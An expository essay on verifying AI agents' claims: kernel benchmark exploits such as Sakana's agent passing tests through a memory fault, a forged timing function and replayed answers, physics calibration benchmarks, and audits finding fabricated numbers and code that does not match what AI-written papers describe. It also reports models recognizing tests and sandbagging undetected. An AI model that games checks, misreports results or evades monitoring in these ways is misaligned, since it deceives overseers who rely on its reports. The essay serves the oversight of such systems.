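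*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that translated 250 PyTorch tasks from KernelBench, a public benchmark, into CUDA. It then wrote about 40 further versions of each kernel, using earlier versions that had passed the test as examples. The test compared each kernel's output with PyTorch's and timed both.

Sakana announced that the agent's kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch on common operations, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). On the project's web page, Lange and colleagues reported speed-ups of up to 381 times for instance normalization, which rescales the data inside a network, and 147 times for multiplying lower triangular matrices, whose entries above the diagonal are all zero. The median speed-up across all 250 tasks was only 1.34 times.

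Sakana also published about 30,000 of the kernels, so outsiders could run them. Those who did could not confirm the announced speed-ups. A Twitter user, @main_horse, tested some of them and found that the agent had exploited a memory fault in the test, which let it avoid the correctness check. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, commented that the system had in effect graded its own work.

### How a kernel could pass without doing the work

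*Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write kernels, describes a fault of this kind in KernelBench's test. The test ran PyTorch's version first and the agent's kernel immediately afterwards. The memory assigned to the kernel's output could therefore still contain PyTorch's answer. If the kernel computed only part of the output, the rest was already there, and the result matched PyTorch's perfectly.

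A kernel that does nothing runs extremely fast, and *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's developers at Stanford Scaling Intelligence, points out that it could even pass the test.

Within days, Sakana apologized and said that the agent had also found other exploits. The company said it had made its test more robust and would revise the paper. Its CEO, David Ha, estimated that the real gain would be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, which summarizes a report by Nikkei Asia. In a revised copy of the paper, the best instance-normalization kernel is about 4 times as fast as PyTorch's, down from the advertised 381 times. For lower triangular matrices, the direct translation ran at about a third of PyTorch's speed, and the best optimized version ran at a little over 4 times PyTorch's speed.

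The revised paper still highlighted speed-ups of more than 50 times for two kinds of operation, and these turned out to be misleading for different reasons. In September 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, went back to KernelBench and classed the tasks behind both as flawed:

- One task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix. The PyTorch code in the benchmark does this the slow way, although it is enough to scale each row by one number. The agent's kernel gave the right answer and really was about 50 times faster than that code, but a competent programmer would have got most of the gain by rewriting the PyTorch.
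- Another task ends by applying softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into shares adding up to 1, to a list with only one number in it. The share is always 1, whatever the input. The agent's kernel hard-coded the 1 and was 124 times faster.

A newer version of Sakana's agent had an average speed-up of 3.13 times on the benchmark's 200 simpler tasks. Without the flawed tasks, the average was 1.49 times, within the range Ha had predicted.

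Sakana says the memory exploit affected only a small percentage of cases. That could still make many of the final results false, because the agent made many attempts at each task and kept the fastest kernel that passed the test. Suppose 2% of kernels exploit a fault, independently of each other. The chance that at least one of 40 kernels for a task does so is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. That kernel would usually be the fastest, so about half of the final results would be false.

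### Eliminating artifacts one at a time

Sakana's mistake was an artifact in the sense that microscopists use the word, and the remedy is the one that Franklin named after Sherlock Holmes. For a measured speed-up, an overseer can do it in four steps:

1. List the ways in which the measurement could be wrong.
2. For each one, work out what it would produce that a real speed-up would not.
3. Run the test that tells the two apart.
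4. Fix whatever turns up, measure again, and go back to the list.

The second step takes some thought. Repeating Sakana's measurement would not have exposed the fault, because the kernel would have found PyTorch's answer in memory every time. Running the kernel before PyTorch takes a minute and can distinguish the memory fault from a real speed-up, because a kernel that relies on PyTorch's answer will fail if it runs first.

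The table applies the same reasoning to the faults that people have found in kernel tests:

| Possible fault | What it predicts | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel's output memory still holds the reference answer | The kernel passes only if the reference runs first | Run the kernel first |
| Some of the work happens where the clock does not measure it | The output is not ready when the clock stops | Wait for all work on the chip to finish, then stop the clock |
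| The kernel stores an answer and replays it | It is fast only when inputs repeat | Use new inputs in every timed run |
| The task has a constant answer | The output ignores the input | Change the input and see whether the output changes |
| The kernel uses less precise numbers | Its errors are the size of 16-bit rounding errors | Compare with a high-precision answer |
| The kernel works only for one size of input | It fails or slows down at other sizes | Try other sizes |
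| The baseline is badly written | The gain vanishes against good code | Compare with the best available version |

The fourth step matters because a large fault can hide smaller ones. Sakana fixed the memory fault and then published results that depended on a constant answer and a slow baseline.

### What the chip cannot do

It would take a long time to run every test in the table on 30,000 kernels. A cheaper first check is to ask whether the reported time is physically possible. Nvidia's H100, the chip that Sakana used, can move at most about 3.35 terabytes per second to and from its main memory. A kernel that has to read 1 GB and write 1 GB therefore needs at least

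2 GB ÷ 3,350 GB per second ≈ 0.0006 seconds, or 0.6 milliseconds.

If the test reports 0.1 milliseconds, the test is faulty or the kernel has not done the work. The overseer can tell this without reading any code.

The chip's arithmetic speed sets a minimum running time too. Stanford Scaling Intelligence works through the example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers, which takes 2 × 4,096³ (about 137 billion) operations. The H100 can do about 990 trillion of these per second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.14 milliseconds. Moving the three matrices takes at least 0.03 milliseconds. Since the chip can do both at once, the minimum for the whole multiplication is the larger of the two times, 0.14 milliseconds.

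The same numbers give the maximum possible speed-up, which is the baseline's time divided by the minimum time. If PyTorch takes 3 milliseconds over the 2 GB job, no kernel can be more than 5 times faster. A speed-up of 147 times would mean moving the data at about 98 terabytes per second, 29 times what the chip can manage. A true speed-up of 147 times is possible only if the baseline runs at less than 0.7% of the chip's limit. Some bad code is that slow, but a speed-up that large is a good reason to check the baseline before announcing anything.

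Franklin counted agreement with a well-supported theory as a reason to believe a result. Rejecting a result because it conflicts with the theory, as here, is usually a stronger inference, since many wrong results also stay within the limit set by the memory chip's speed. A kernel that skips half of its work may be only twice as fast as it should be and still take much longer than the minimum time.

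The overseer also has to calculate the limit for the work the task requires. With two lower triangular matrices, a legitimate kernel can skip about five-sixths of the multiplications because they involve zeros, and someone who used the limit for full matrices might mistake its speed for evidence of cheating. If the data are small enough to stay in the chip's cache, a kernel can also read them faster than main memory would allow.

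### Repairs to the benchmarks

*Kevin* fixed the memory fault by running the agent's kernel before the reference. Stanford Scaling Intelligence repaired or replaced the tasks whose answers were nearly constant and added more varied random inputs. It also made many tasks bigger, because dozens of them had finished within microseconds and the fixed time needed to start a kernel obscured the differences between good and bad kernels. After the change, one simple operation took about 7 milliseconds instead of 0.013.

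Sakana's new benchmark tests each kernel with several input sizes and starting conditions. The tests showed that some kernels the agent had tuned for one size lost their advantage at others. The company also had language models check the kernels for mistakes before running them. The check for numerical errors was right 73% of the time on a set where guessing would score about 50%, so it was useful for saving computer time but much too inaccurate to certify a kernel.

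Agents kept finding faults in 2026. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) found that about 10% of the kernels from another team's released model still gamed a set of basic KernelBench tasks. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), which scores kernels against hardware limits, had to reject 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total:

| Exploit | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Computing with less precise numbers, then converting the result back | 259 |
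| Replacing the timing function so that it reports shorter times | 134 |
| Moving work to a queue that the clock does not cover | 100 |
| Saving the right answer during the correctness check and replaying it during the timing | 67 |
| Other | 29 |

The second and fourth exploits are hard to explain as honest mistakes. Less precise arithmetic is more ambiguous, because programmers often use it legitimately and an agent may not have understood that the task ruled it out. The overseer has to reject the kernel whether or not the mistake was honest.

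Other kernels are simply wrong. Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, ran twelve stricter tests on 2,638 kernels that a public system had already accepted as correct. The original test had tried a few random inputs at a single size and accepted any output close to the reference. Shrestha found that 39.5% of the kernels had faults that would count as errors at any tolerance. Some returned an ordinary number where the true answer was infinite or undefined, and others gave different answers from one run to the next. When less clear-cut failures are included, 62.1% of the kernels failed at least one test.

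*KernelBench-Verified* (2026) is more encouraging. It added hidden tests and let the PyTorch baseline use a faster number format that the chip supports, then had two AI judges look for cheating among the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch. The judges agreed that only six cheated, and two of those were arguably legitimate. That rate is far below Shrestha's 39.5%, mostly because *KernelBench-Verified* looked for deliberate exploits among kernels that had already survived better tests, while Shrestha counted every kind of error among kernels that had passed a loose one. Even so, one of the judges flagged eight more kernels that used incorrect algebra and happened to give nearly the right numbers on the hidden tests.

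### Errors that nobody has listed

A checklist can only rule out the errors on it. The hidden tests in *KernelBench-Verified* varied the kind of numbers a kernel received, and the kernels that got past them exploited something else, such as dimensions the benchmark never changed. Stanford Scaling Intelligence warns that when its developers patch one exploit, new ones appear that are often harder to detect.

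Sakana's agent kept whatever scored highest. A search of that kind will favor any exploit the overseer hasn't blocked, even if the agent doesn't know it is an exploit. A list of exploits that was nearly complete for human programmers may therefore be far from complete for an agent, and the false-pass rate may be higher for this year's agent than the overseer measured last year.

One response is to remove opportunities to exploit the test, so that the overseer has fewer exploits to predict. *CANN Bench* (2026) requires the evaluator, not the submitted code, to control everything involved in the measurement. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs the clock and the accuracy check in separate processes that the kernel cannot reach. An agent then can't replace the timing function, even by a method the overseer hadn't thought of.

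*RealisticTritonBench* also tests each kernel inside the full software that would use it. This catches many faults nobody has listed, because a kernel that only appears fast will not make the whole system faster. The test is less likely to catch a kernel that gives a wrong answer on rare inputs, since the system may run for a long time before receiving one.

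## TheoPhysEval: calibration against known answers

To calibrate an agent, the overseer gives it problems with known answers and counts how many it gets right. The overseer doesn't need to predict how the agent will go wrong. Physicists similarly test a new spectrometer on hydrogen, because its spectrum is known.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents this way on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. Experts supplied the problems, which had to relate to current research and have answers that were easy to check, hard to guess and impossible to look up. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less, while an expert in a neighboring specialty would take much longer.

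Some contributors sent problems from their research notes that they had solved but never published. More often, they took a problem from one of their recent papers and altered it enough to change the answer. For example, one paper studied a kind of stretched-out black hole in five-dimensional spacetime, and the new problem asked about the four-dimensional version. One of the paper's authors needed about a day to redo the calculation.

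Physicists often write their answers as formulas, which are hard to grade automatically because the same formula can take many forms. Chandra and colleagues therefore supplied values for the quantities in each problem, including some irrelevant ones, and asked for numerical answers. For example, one contributor originally asked for the rate at which axions, a hypothetical type of particle, turn into photons inside a solid. The agents had to give the rate for two specified axion masses.

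Each agent tried the whole set once with web search and once without:

| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra's run with web search cost $116.28, or about $2.33 per problem. It failed only one problem, which was to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve. The contributor's solution stretched the usual meaning of "differential equation", and Chandra and colleagues concede that the problem might seem unfair. They would have accepted any other equation that fit the curve well, but no agent found one.

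### What 49 out of 50 can support

Fifty problems are a small sample, so Astra's true success rate on problems like these could be somewhat above or below 98%. A standard 95% interval includes every rate p for which the observed 98% is within 1.96 standard errors:

|0.98 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ 50)

Solving for p gives a range from 89.5% to 99.6%. Astra's error rate on such calculations may therefore be anywhere from about one in 250 to about one in ten. Showing that an agent is extremely reliable would take a much bigger test. Even an agent with a perfect score would have to solve about 300 problems before an overseer could be 95% confident that its error rate was below 1%.

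The result is most useful to an overseer who receives a single calculation of the same kind, with a definite answer that known methods can reach. Before any further check, the odds that Astra's answer is right are about 49 to 1, or at least 8 to 1 at the bottom of the interval. The overseer can use these odds as a prior, which Mayo thought scientists seldom have.

The 98% is a much weaker guide to whether a long argument is right. If a paper depends on 20 such calculations and nobody checks them, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. The two ends of the interval around the 98% give chances of 11% and 92%.

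The rate can also be misleading for surprising results. Suppose an agent does 1,000 routine calculations and gets 20 wrong, and 10 of its correct answers are surprising. Wrong answers often look surprising too. If all 20 do, 20 of the 30 surprising results are wrong, even though the agent is right 98% of the time. People are also most likely to hear about the surprising results.

A correct final answer doesn't guarantee a correct derivation either. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examined 237 solutions by three earlier models to difficult physics questions. Of the 154 solutions with correct final answers, 24 contained an error in the reasoning. Most of these errors were harmless, such as a false start that the model later repaired, but in two solutions the argument for the answer failed. One question asked whether a violin's resonance frequency goes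 up or down when the player puts a mute on the bridge. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the amplitude falls, not the frequency.

Finally, someone else had already picked the question and made it precise before the agent started. Chandra and colleagues think physicists still need to do this, because agents asked for new problems tend to dwell on details that people find uninteresting. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents did not fully solve any of them. Research from start to finish also takes agents more work. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which tests agents on this kind of research, reports that Astra at its highest setting spent an average of 1.7 hours and $26.91 on each task, more than ten times the cost of a TheoPhysEval problem.

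Even for a single routine calculation, an overseer can rely on the calibration only if four things are true:

- The known answers are right.
- The test problems resemble the new claim.
- The agent can't simply recall the answers.
- The agent doesn't behave differently because it recognizes a test.

### Errors in the answer key

Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, Astra's answer was right in every case.

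This is impressive, but it also shows a weakness in the test, because people had a reason to look for a mistake in the key only when Astra disagreed with it. If an expert and Astra had made the same mistake, Astra's answer would have counted as correct. Einstein and de Haas went wrong in a similar way when they stopped looking for errors once their result matched the theory. Shared mistakes are a realistic worry because some experts had used AI tools to help solve their own problems.

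Older physics benchmarks have much worse answer keys. Ansari and colleagues had physicists review 308 cases in which a model seemed to have failed:

| Source of the apparent error | Cases |
|---|---|
| Faulty question or reference answer | 194 |
| Grader that rejected a correct answer | 95 |
| Real error by the model | 19 |

One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18. One question asked for the energy of a magnetic system without specifying which of two common conventions to use, although the answers differ by a factor of four. For four of the six benchmarks, the reviewers looked only at questions that one strong model had failed on every attempt. Faulty questions are bound to be common among those, so the reviewers' figures don't mean that most benchmark questions are faulty.

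A wrong key usually makes a good agent look worse than it is, which is a fairly safe mistake for an overseer to make. A wrong key is more dangerous when an AI checker uses it to review an agent's reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven models 82 solutions that ended in a wrong answer. The prompt supplied the true answer, the solution's own wrong answer described as known to be correct, or no answer. When given the wrong answer, the checkers flagged a share of solutions that was 66 percentage points lower than with the true answer, and 39 points lower than with no answer.

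The checkers also flagged errors in far more of the sound solutions when the prompt included a wrong reference answer, and 83% of the new flags pointed to a specific step in the middle of the derivation. Yeadon and colleagues judged 16 of the 99 reference answers they reviewed closely to be wrong or physically defective, so this can happen in practice. An overseer who wants to know whether a checker can follow an argument should therefore test it without giving it the reference answer.

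### Weber's gravitational waves

Experts could settle their disagreements with Astra by rereading their own derivations. The physicist Joseph Weber's 1969 claim to have detected gravitational waves, the ripples in spacetime that Einstein's theory predicts, was harder to settle. His detectors were large aluminum bars that should vibrate very slightly when a wave passes. Six other experiments looked for the waves and found nothing.

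This dispute was Harry Collins's main example of the experimenters' regress. A good detector is one that finds the right result, but nobody knew whether there were any waves strong enough to find. Scientists could therefore blame either Weber's detector or the other six, depending on whether they believed him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Collins concluded that scientists escape the regress by negotiating with one another, under the influence of their careers and interests, and not by applying criteria of evidence.

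Allan Franklin replied that Weber's critics had good reasons for rejecting his result. The critics put pulses of known energy into their detectors and detected them. Neither Weber nor the critics could detect such pulses with Weber's method of analysis. The critics also tried his method on their own data, in case their own method was missing the waves, and still found nothing. Weber also admitted to a programming error that had created false matches between his two detectors.

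Collins answered that the pulses are only a stand-in for gravitational waves. A detector that picks up pulses can be expected to pick up gravitational waves only if the waves affect the bar in much the same way, and nobody had a known wave to compare. Weber could have insisted that real waves had a different form, which his method happened to suit. In Collins's account, Weber gave up much of his case by agreeing to calibrate with pulses.

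In *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* (2021), Boyd defends calibration on the grounds that using a stand-in keeps it from being circular. Physicists start with a tentative assumption about how the stand-in relates to the real thing, and later results can force them to revise that assumption. This seems right to me in practice, although Collins is also right that the resemblance between the two is an assumption.

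 The critics tested part of that assumption when they searched for pulses longer than the ones they expected.

TheoPhysEval results are more useful to an overseer when the new claim resembles the test problems. A calculation that adapts a published method is very similar to them. An agent's claim to have found a new kind of particle in old data would be much less similar, so 49 correct calculations would give the overseer little reason to trust it.

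Weber also accidentally ran a second kind of calibration when he reported matches between data that two detectors had recorded four hours apart. No gravitational wave could have caused those matches, so his analysis was finding signals in noise. Detecting a known pulse shows that a method can find a real signal, but measuring how often it produces false results requires data with no signal to find.

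Agents need cases of this kind too. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with a valid version and a physically impossible one. Three recent models failed to reject the impossible version in 12 of 90 replies, or 13%. When Yang and Wang retested four models and asked them to name any flaw, three rejected more of the impossible problems, but three also solved fewer of the valid ones. In TheoPhysEval, Astra without web search wrongly dismissed two solvable problems as impossible. An overseer therefore needs to measure how often an agent accepts impossible problems and how often it rejects solvable ones.

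### Recalling answers and recognizing tests

Most agents did about as well without web search as with it, even on problems that depend on detailed formulas from particular papers. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorized much of the physics literature. That knowledge would also help with a new calculation, so it doesn't make the test flawed, though memorized answers would.

Changing a published problem gives some protection against models recalling the answer. On the black-hole problem, Gemini and GLM used the paper's five-dimensional formulas without adapting them to four dimensions, and got the wrong answer. But the experts who used AI tools may have exposed their problems to the companies that train the models. The protection also weakens once a solution is published, as happened with one problem soon after the test. OpenAI had a similar concern when Astra scored 100%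 on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. The company built a new version from vulnerabilities of the previous three months, which the model was less likely to have seen.

An agent may also recognize that a problem is a test. One TheoPhysEval problem asks for three areas, B₁, B₂ and B₃, and then for the value of (B₁ + 10⁵B₂ + 10⁶B₃)/d², rounded up to one decimal place. No physicist would want that number for its own sake, so an agent could easily guess that its answer is being graded.

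OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how people will grade, reward or monitor it. The company says awareness of evaluations limits what its alignment tests show. It also found that Astra, when told to evade monitoring, could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected.

An agent's ability to recognize a test is probably a minor problem for physics calculations, because the agent can't fake a correct number. At most, it might take more care over a test than over ordinary work. The problem matters much more when the overseer is testing honesty, such as whether an agent will report that its own check failed. An agent that recognizes the test can report that failure and then hide a later one in ordinary work.

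### The false signal at LIGO

Physicists had to solve much the same problem with people. LIGO is a pair of American observatories that detect gravitational waves by using lasers to measure tiny changes in the lengths of four-kilometer tunnels. A few team members were allowed to secretly insert false signals by moving the detectors' mirrors as a real wave would. Hundreds of their colleagues knew this might happen, but not when.

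On September 16, 2010, the software picked out a strong signal within minutes. It seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so the scientists called it the Big Dog. They alerted astronomers, checked the instruments and spent about six months on the analysis. To find out how often noise alone would produce such a signal, they shifted one detector's data in time, so that any match with the other detector's data had to be accidental. They estimated that this would happen less than once in 7,000 years and drafted a paper announcing the discovery. In March 2011, their leaders revealed that the signal was fake.

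The team had passed the test, since it found the signal and was ready to report it. An earlier test, in September 2007, had gone less well. The leaders inserted a weaker signal, and the scientists noticed it but eventually decided that the evidence was too weak to claim a detection.

These tests covered everything from the mirrors to the arguments over the wording of the paper. Nobody could save their best work for the tests, because they couldn't tell a test from a real signal. Collins's objection still partly applies, because the false signals had the shape that theory predicted. But when LIGO detected its first real wave in September 2015, the search that noticed it first did not assume a particular shape.

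An overseer could test a research agent, and the people who review its work, in a similar way:

1. Someone outside the team takes a real dataset and either plants an effect of known size in it or removes any effect by shuffling the labels. That person keeps a record where neither the agent nor the reviewers can read it.
2. The agent receives the dataset as an ordinary assignment, mixed in with real ones.
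3. The agent, the automated checks and the reviewers do their usual work and commit to a decision.
4. The person who altered the data reveals the record, and the team withdraws any false finding before others rely on it.

The share of planted effects that the team accepts estimates its true-pass rate for that kind of finding. The datasets with no effect show how often the team ends up reporting a false claim. If it reports an effect in three of 50 such datasets, the estimated rate is 6%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 16%.

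The changes have to be made in the raw data, just as LIGO made its changes by moving the mirrors, or the test will skip the early steps where many errors occur. They also have to be hard to spot. An agent that can read file histories may notice that someone recently edited the data, and a planted effect may look suspiciously clean. Human review is the main expense, because reviewers have to check the false findings as carefully as the real ones.

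## Science One: tracing each reported number to a record

The false signals at LIGO tested a whole team's procedure, but they could not show whether a particular number in a paper came from a real measurement. Franklin's strategies depend on the assumption that it did. That assumption is mostly safe with people, though Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, cite a review of surveys in which about 2% of scientists admitted to having fabricated, falsified or modified data at least once.

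The assumption is much less safe with agents. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a benchmark whose scores run from 0 to 1. The agent had calculated a different quantity and presented it as the benchmark's score. Its paper was otherwise coherent, with a baseline of 1,537,927.99 and sensible conclusions. In another paper, the same agent reported a score within about 3% of what its code achieved, but the code contained none of the techniques the paper described.

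Meng's team at Google built a research agent to avoid such failures, and an audit to find them in other agents' papers. Meng and Pfister (2026), in *Science One Framework*, announced the agent in July. It follows a standard called chain-of-evidence, under which every claim must have a recorded chain back to a source, and the chain must really support the claim. The source depends on the kind of claim:

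| Claim | What it must lead back to |
|---|---|
| Citation | A real publication that fits the paper's description of it |
| Number | A recorded output, such as a line in a log |
| Method | The code that carries it out |
| Conclusion | The numbers and methods it rests on |

Science One creates these links while the research is going on:

1. It searches a database of scholarly papers and reads up to 100 of them in full. Its references come from this search and not from the model's memory.
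2. Several agents write and improve solutions in parallel. The task's own evaluator scores each one, and the scores go into a read-only record.
3. A model drafts an outline in which every factual claim has a tag, such as a line number in a log. An ordinary program checks that the tagged files exist and that the main score matches the best run. Another model looks for contradictions and exaggeration.
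4. A model writes the paper from the outline, and a verifier compares each claim with its tagged source. The system rewrites or removes claims that fail, then strips the tags from the finished paper.

In 15 of Science One's papers, the verifier found 639 numerical claims and matched 627 (98%) to the log. Most of the 12 failures were false alarms, such as treating the "80" in "80GB GPU" as a result. But the verifier accepts any number within 5% of the logged one, so it would accept a claim of 83% accuracy when the logged accuracy was 80%. Many papers report improvements smaller than three percentage points as their main result.

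### Auditing 75 papers

The audit needs only the finished paper, its code and its bibliography, so it also works on systems that keep no tags. Meng and colleagues ran Science One and four other systems on five optimization problems from computer systems research, such as scheduling database transactions. All five systems used the same underlying model, and each wrote three papers per problem.

The audit reruns the submitted code to check the score and looks up every reference. Language models vote on whether the code breaks the task's rules and whether the method section describes the code. People reviewed everything that the score, reference and rule checks flagged, and a sample of the verdicts on method sections.

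| System | Scores that reproduced | Papers that broke the rules | Nonexistent references | Methods that matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| Science One | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

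The scores cover only 12 papers per system because one problem's score depends on hardware speed. Meng and colleagues had to adapt the other systems to these problems. The adaptation probably caused many of AI Scientist-v2's failures, so they advise against comparing it with the rest on rules and methods. DeepScientist's references are harder to excuse, because the system had search tools and instructions to use them but never called them in any of its 15 writing sessions.

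Reviewers confirmed 22 errors in the reported scores, including some on the problem that the table leaves out:

| Error | Papers |
|---|---|
| The score differed from the rerun | 13 |
| The score belonged to a different version of the code | 4 |
| The paper gave no usable score | 2 |
| The paper and the code measured different things | 2 |
| The code could not be rerun in the time allowed | 1 |

Nine of the 13 differences in the first row were under 5%, which is small enough to be random variation between runs. But in all nine, the paper reported a better result than the rerun produced. If each difference had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of this would be 1 in 512. An agent that runs noisy code several times and reports the best score would produce this pattern without inventing anything.

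The mismatches between methods and code were often large. Excluding AI Scientist-v2, the audit found 95 of them in 25 papers. In 49 cases, part of the described method was missing or broken, and in 37 the code used a fundamentally different kind of algorithm. The other nine, all from AutoResearchClaw, involved undisclosed code that seemed designed to mislead an evaluation.

Science One did much better than the other systems, but its results have more problems than the table shows. Meng and Pfister say that the other systems often described sophisticated algorithms, such as "hybrid neuro-symbolic solvers", when their code was a simple heuristic. One of Science One's own papers misdescribed its code in the same way, and the system's verifier missed it.

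Another of Science One's solutions exploited the evaluator. The task was to rearrange a table so that a language model could reuse more of its earlier computation. Science One's code moved values into the wrong columns, but the evaluator counted rows and characters without checking that values stayed in the right columns. Only one of the five AI judges objected, so the audit recorded no violation. Rerunning the code would not have exposed the exploit, because it earns the same score every time.

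Also, even with a perfect result on 12 papers, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. The real uncertainty is larger because the 12 papers cover only four problems.

### FabScore: checking every number afterwards

Science One's audit reruns one main score per paper. Chen, Zhao and colleagues check far more numbers in *FABSCORE*. Their tool, FabScore, uses a coding agent to extract the numerical results from a paper's tables and text. The agent looks for evidence in the code and logs, and runs the experiment if that evidence isn't enough.

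Chen and colleagues applied FabScore to 144 papers by AI systems, which contained 6,978 claims. FabScore verified 50.0% of the claims, found a mismatch in 21.2% and could not settle 28.8%. Some papers came from a 2025 conference for research with AI as the main author, and 16 of the 27 accepted papers in the sample had at least one mismatch. The conference's AI reviewers had raised concerns about only 14% of the mismatches that FabScore found there, mostly because they read the papers and not the code.

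FabScore labels every mismatch a "fabrication", whether it comes from a wrongly coded formula or a made-up number, so the label suggests more dishonesty than the data show. In the most common type of mismatch, the code did not run the experiment the paper described, often because it used fixed or simulated values in place of a real component. In 86% of the cases where the reported number itself was wrong, it contradicted a log that the system had already stored. One paper claimed a gain of about 10 percentage points, but its results file showed 2.2.

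Human reviewers checked 144 of these mismatches and confirmed 142, or 98.6%. Chen and colleagues did not measure how many mismatches FabScore misses, but they compared the coding agent they chose with another on the same 30 papers. The other agent raised more false alarms but found 270 mismatches that reviewers confirmed. If both agents counted claims in the same way, the chosen agent found at most 142 of 270, or 53%. The true rate of mismatches in the 144 papers is therefore probably well above 21.2%.

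Finding a mismatch between a paper and its code is hard even for strong models. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) tested 22 models on finding discrepancies between papers and their code, and the best models found only 46.7% of the 92 real ones. Many of those were subtler than a wrong algorithm, so Science One's judges may do better on their coarser question. Still, 14 matches out of 15 means that the judges found no major mismatch in 14 papers, and they could have missed some.

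### EviBound: no record, no claim

An overseer can also refuse to accept a claim until its record exists. Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, gave eight small machine-learning tasks to agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With only prompts to reflect on and criticize their work, the agents reported success on all eight, but none had verifiable evidence.

EviBound adds two checks. Before the code runs, the agents must list the evidence they will produce, and the first check rejects placeholders such as "to be generated". After the code runs, the second check uses MLflow, a program that logs experiments, to verify that the run exists, that it finished, and that the promised files are there. With both checks, seven tasks passed and the first check blocked the eighth.

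The rise from zero to seven may overstate the effect of the checks, because logging was optional in the version without them and some of the eight tasks may have been done but not recorded. Chen also tried the second check alone and counts two of those tasks as "hallucinated", although the check caught both. The first check mainly saved the agents time on runs that were bound to fail. Eight tasks and one old model are too few to show how well this works in general. The experiment does show that an agent may report success without evidence, and that software can enforce a rule that prompts did not.

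### From a sentence to its code

Suppose an agent's paper contains this invented sentence: "Our data filter raised test accuracy to 87.3%, 2.1 points above the baseline." An overseer could trace it as follows:

1. The sentence's tag leads to the metrics file of run 0417, which gives a test accuracy of 0.873. The baseline's file, from run 0398, gives 0.852, so the subtraction is right.
2. The log server lists both runs as finished. It also has a hash of each metrics file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. The overseer recomputes the hashes, and they match.
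3. Run 0417 used code version 9f2c1e. The overseer opens that version, not the latest one, and confirms that the filter is there and that the run's command switched it on.
4. The overseer reruns that version with the recorded data and random seed, and gets 87.3% again.

EviBound's checks cover part of the second step. Science One's tags cover the first, and its audit covers something like the third and fourth.

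Every link holds, but the overseer then compares the commands for the two runs and finds that the filtered model trained for 30 passes through the data and the baseline for only 10. The extra training could explain the whole improvement, so the claim that the filter raised accuracy is unsupported. No record contradicts the paper, because its numbers are accurate and it doesn't state that the training times were equal.

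The records were still useful because they let the overseer see the flaw. But they don't show what the baseline would have scored after 30 passes, so someone has to train it for that long to find out.

### When the records agree and the claim is false

The fourth step repeats the same computation with the same flaw, so it is not a replication, though it may feel like one. Some replays test even less. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system for recording and replaying agents' work. One of its modes gives the agent the stored responses from the original run instead of calling the model. This can show what happened, but the model's answers are bound to be the same. A fresh replication collects new data, so it could produce a different result.

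A rerun can even reproduce a number that was never measured. FabScore found a conference paper that reported a success rate of 85.5%, plus or minus 4.5. The paper defined success as an agent reaching its goal, but the script just added random noise to a fixed rate of 0.85, so anyone who ran it would get about the same result.

It is fairly common for code to reproduce a paper's reported results without matching the paper's claims. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 96 code repositories written by agents. Thirty-three reproduced their reported results, but in eight of those the code did not match the paper's claims. An overseer who only reran the code would have accepted all eight.

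Science One's audit doesn't check a paper's conclusions, which need a separate check. In *From Prose to Properties*, He, Liu and Chen (2026) turn a claim such as "our method beats the baseline on every dataset" into a small program that tests it against the recorded results. Of 243 claims, they could link only 54 to suitable evidence and decide 40, of which eight failed. Two of the failures were errors in published papers, where a sentence contradicted the paper's own table. Four came from mistakes in the records, not the papers. A pass supports the claim only for the cases the program checked, so this method also depends on which experiments the agent ran.

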